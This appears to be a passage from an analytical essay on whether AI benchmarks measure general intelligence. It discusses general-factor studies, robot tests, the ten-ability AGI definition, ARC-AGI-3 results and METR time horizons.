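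In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac used a larger sample of 591 models and 12 tests and found a stronger general factor. It had an average loading of 0.81 and explained 65.6% of the variation. But a single factor did not fit the data well, so they added a second, weaker factor for knowledge, reading and writing.

Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models not yet trained to follow instructions. They used principal component analysis, a related method that summarises many scores in a few weighted averages. The first average drew on every test, the second mostly on mathematics and programming, and the third mostly on programming.

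More recent data give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reported that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks, each with a loading above 0.76. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) also reported 75%, for eight tests in Danish. These percentages come from different methods and samples, so they do not show that the factor has grown stronger since 2023. But a model that does well on one written test will probably do well on another. This may be why BBQ, which is meant to test bias, ranked models much as reasoning tests did.

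A strong general factor also makes a long list of high scores less impressive, because the results are far from independent.

### General ability, or just size?

Language models vary widely in size, and larger ones have usually trained on more text. These differences alone could make their scores on different tests rise together, even if the tests drew on completely separate abilities. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because both feet and vocabulary grow with age.

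Burnell and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, so about half of its variation (0.70²) is associated with size. Shared training data could have the same effect, since a larger collection of text covers more history as well as more algebra. The 77 models in Ruan and colleagues' study also came from only 21 families, and models in the same family share much of their design and training data. Ilić and Gignac ask in their subtitle whether the general factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what a model has already learned.

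Psychologists deal with this problem by comparing people of the same age. The nearest equivalent would be to compare models of the same size trained on the same amount of text and see how much of the correlation remained.

How far a gain on one test predicts gains on others depends on how the developers achieved it. Training a larger model on more text probably raises its other scores too, but training it for the test may not. Fine-tuning on treebanks made language models much better at parsing but, as Matsuda and colleagues found, worse at other tasks. Someone relying on the general factor would have expected them to improve at those tasks as well.

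### From language scores to robots

Training on web text and images seems to help robots, as RT-2's success with unfamiliar objects suggested. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared vision-language models by fine-tuning each in the same way to control a robot. Starting from a pretrained model worked better than starting from scratch, but a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it controlled the robot after fine-tuning.

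*Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) uses eight of these models to test a different predictor, which compares a model's internal representations with recorded robot movements before any training on robots. With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 for researchers to distinguish it from chance, so these comparisons could easily miss a moderate link.

The robot tests may also be flawed, because some of them hardly require language. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 44.6% for one trained without them. The scenes were so similar to those in training that the policy could usually identify the task from the scene alone, so a better understanding of English could hardly have improved the score. *RoboSemanticBench* (2026) avoids this shortcut by keeping the movement the same and varying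 what the instruction means.

The laundry column in the invented table is therefore exaggerated, but we have little reason to expect a record score on a language test to bring robots closer to folding shirts.

### Broader tests

If most language benchmarks measure roughly the same thing, adding more of them will not reveal much about generality. Researchers have tried several ways to design broader tests.

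| Measure | What the system has to do | Does speech count? | Does physical skill count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios of Adams and colleagues, 2012 | Seven scenarios, from school reading to making coffee in a stranger's house | Depends on the scenario | Depends on the scenario |
| *A Definition of AGI*, 2025 | Tests of ten mental abilities | Yes, as part of one ability | Hardly at all |
| ARC-AGI-3, 2026 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | No | No |
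| METR's time horizons, since 2025 | Mostly software tasks, graded by how long they take people | No | No |

The 2012 scenarios are the broadest tests, but they never became a shared benchmark with yearly scores. One scenario was learning a wide range of video games, which ARC-AGI-3 now tests in a simpler form. The closest 2026 result to the coffee test is Beijing's restaurant contest.

### Ten abilities

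*A Definition of AGI* gives each of its ten abilities a weight of 10%, so a system that matched a well-educated adult on all of them would score 100%. It gave GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023), out of 10 | GPT-5 (2025), out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
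| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 is over a year old, so 57% probably understates what the best models of late 2026 would score.

The older language benchmarks are only a small part of this definition. Speech recognition is one part of auditory processing, alongside rhythm, musical judgement and the quality of the system's own voice. Parsing is not included, although the reading and writing category includes knowledge of English usage.

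The ten abilities come from a psychological theory that predates the dispute over AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this keeps anyone from dropping an ability after seeing that a favoured system lacks it. But a system can cover all ten without showing that it copes with conditions unlike those in its training. The definition also has no fixed set of questions, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the answers, but two assessors may give the same model different scores.

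An average can also hide a serious gap. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A person with that deficit would need constant care. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore varies how the ten scores combine, using an exponent, p:

combined score = ((a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here a₁ to a₁₀ are the scores as fractions of full marks. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and GPT-5 scores 57%. When p is 0.5, weak abilities count for more, and GPT-5 scores 49%. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, and a single zero makes the total zero. The right exponent depends on how far strong abilities can make up for missing ones. For example, a model with no lasting memory can still keep written notes, so a total of zero seems too harsh.

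### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series follows Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. Its first two versions used puzzles in which a system studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions at each step. It has to find out by experiment which cells form objects, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

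The score compares the number of actions the system needs for each level with the number people need when they are also playing for the first time. A system scores 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. People can solve all the games, and the organisers keep the test games hidden so nobody can memorise them.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best model scored 0.51%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% by early December. A test intended to show what AI still lacked was therefore largely solved within nine months, whereas parsers took 23 years to go from 88 to 96 on the Wall Street Journal.

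These figures come from the organisers' standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. If the software also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scores 100%. Gemini 4 Argon's score rises from 49.8% to 97.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a July example of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

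It is debatable which of these scores is right. The standard software makes it easier to compare companies, but people don't forget their reasoning after every move, so the higher scores are arguably a fairer comparison with humans. Keeping a record also helps with almost any long task, so it isn't tuning for this test in particular.

Zeng and colleagues' software is more specialised. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan moves. The team reported 99% on the public games, but they reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result, a second chance that a person playing for the first time doesn't get.

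Tuning is easier to see in ARC-AGI-2. The winner of this year's contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A network that small cannot have much general knowledge, so a system built for grid puzzles can evidently earn a substantial score without it.

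There is also evidence of more general methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system based on an open language model that scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. The system tested hypotheses through short sequences of actions and saved the rules it confirmed in files. Frieder attributes the result to many engineering choices working together, an explanation the builders of Stanley might also have given for their result.

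ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, is planning a fourth version for early 2027 that will test whether systems can invent new ideas. As with RoboCup@Home, whose tests keep getting harder, nobody can use a single score to track progress across all the versions.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that should be harder to outgrow. Its researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, then record which tasks each model completes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, they fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. In simplified notation:

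P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as t increases, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours and a 20% chance of completing one that takes 64 hours.

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The measurement includes a human comparison, which the main speech leaderboard lacks.

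But the same increase in task length does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

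The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler calculated that if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

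Saturation has affected time horizons too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so the researchers had to add longer ones. When METR revised the collection in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

Developers can also tune models to the test. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks were of the length that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Most of these involved cybersecurity or training machine-learning models, skills that companies were already working hard to improve. Solving one or two more would have raised a model's time horizon considerably.

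Success on these tasks may also be weak evidence of ability at work that a program cannot check. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Computer-checked tasks, like running on a track, suit reinforcement learning because a program can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded.

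### Does general intelligence need a body?

All these measures except the 2012 scenarios leave out nearly everything that robot contests test. Whether that matters depends partly on which claim one makes about the role of a body in intelligence.

Language models are strong evidence against the broad claim that a system cannot become intelligent without a body, because they learned from recorded data to discuss almost any subject and to prove theorems. Defenders of embodiment can reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the models depend on human experience. That may well be true, but it would mean that a system can get the benefit of a body without having one.

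The other claim is that general intelligence includes physical skill by definition. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is a sensible reason to ignore a weak motor. A person who becomes paralysed can no longer make coffee, but nobody would call them less intelligent.

The household contest in Beijing shows a problem with this reasoning. Most teams chose remote control, which suggested that software limited their robots more than motors or grippers did. The robots lacked the ability to decide how to move, which seems to be as much a mental ability as solving a puzzle. The definition's own boundary is not entirely clear either, since its speed tests include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer.

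A forecast about mathematics or software can reasonably leave out physical skill, but Nilsson's test has to include it. The test measures whether machines can do most of the jobs people do for pay, and many of those jobs involve lifting, cleaning or repairing things.

Including physical skill would change an average score only modestly. If it were an eleventh ability with the same weight as the others, and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%. A model with full marks on the other ten abilities and no physical skill would still score 91%.
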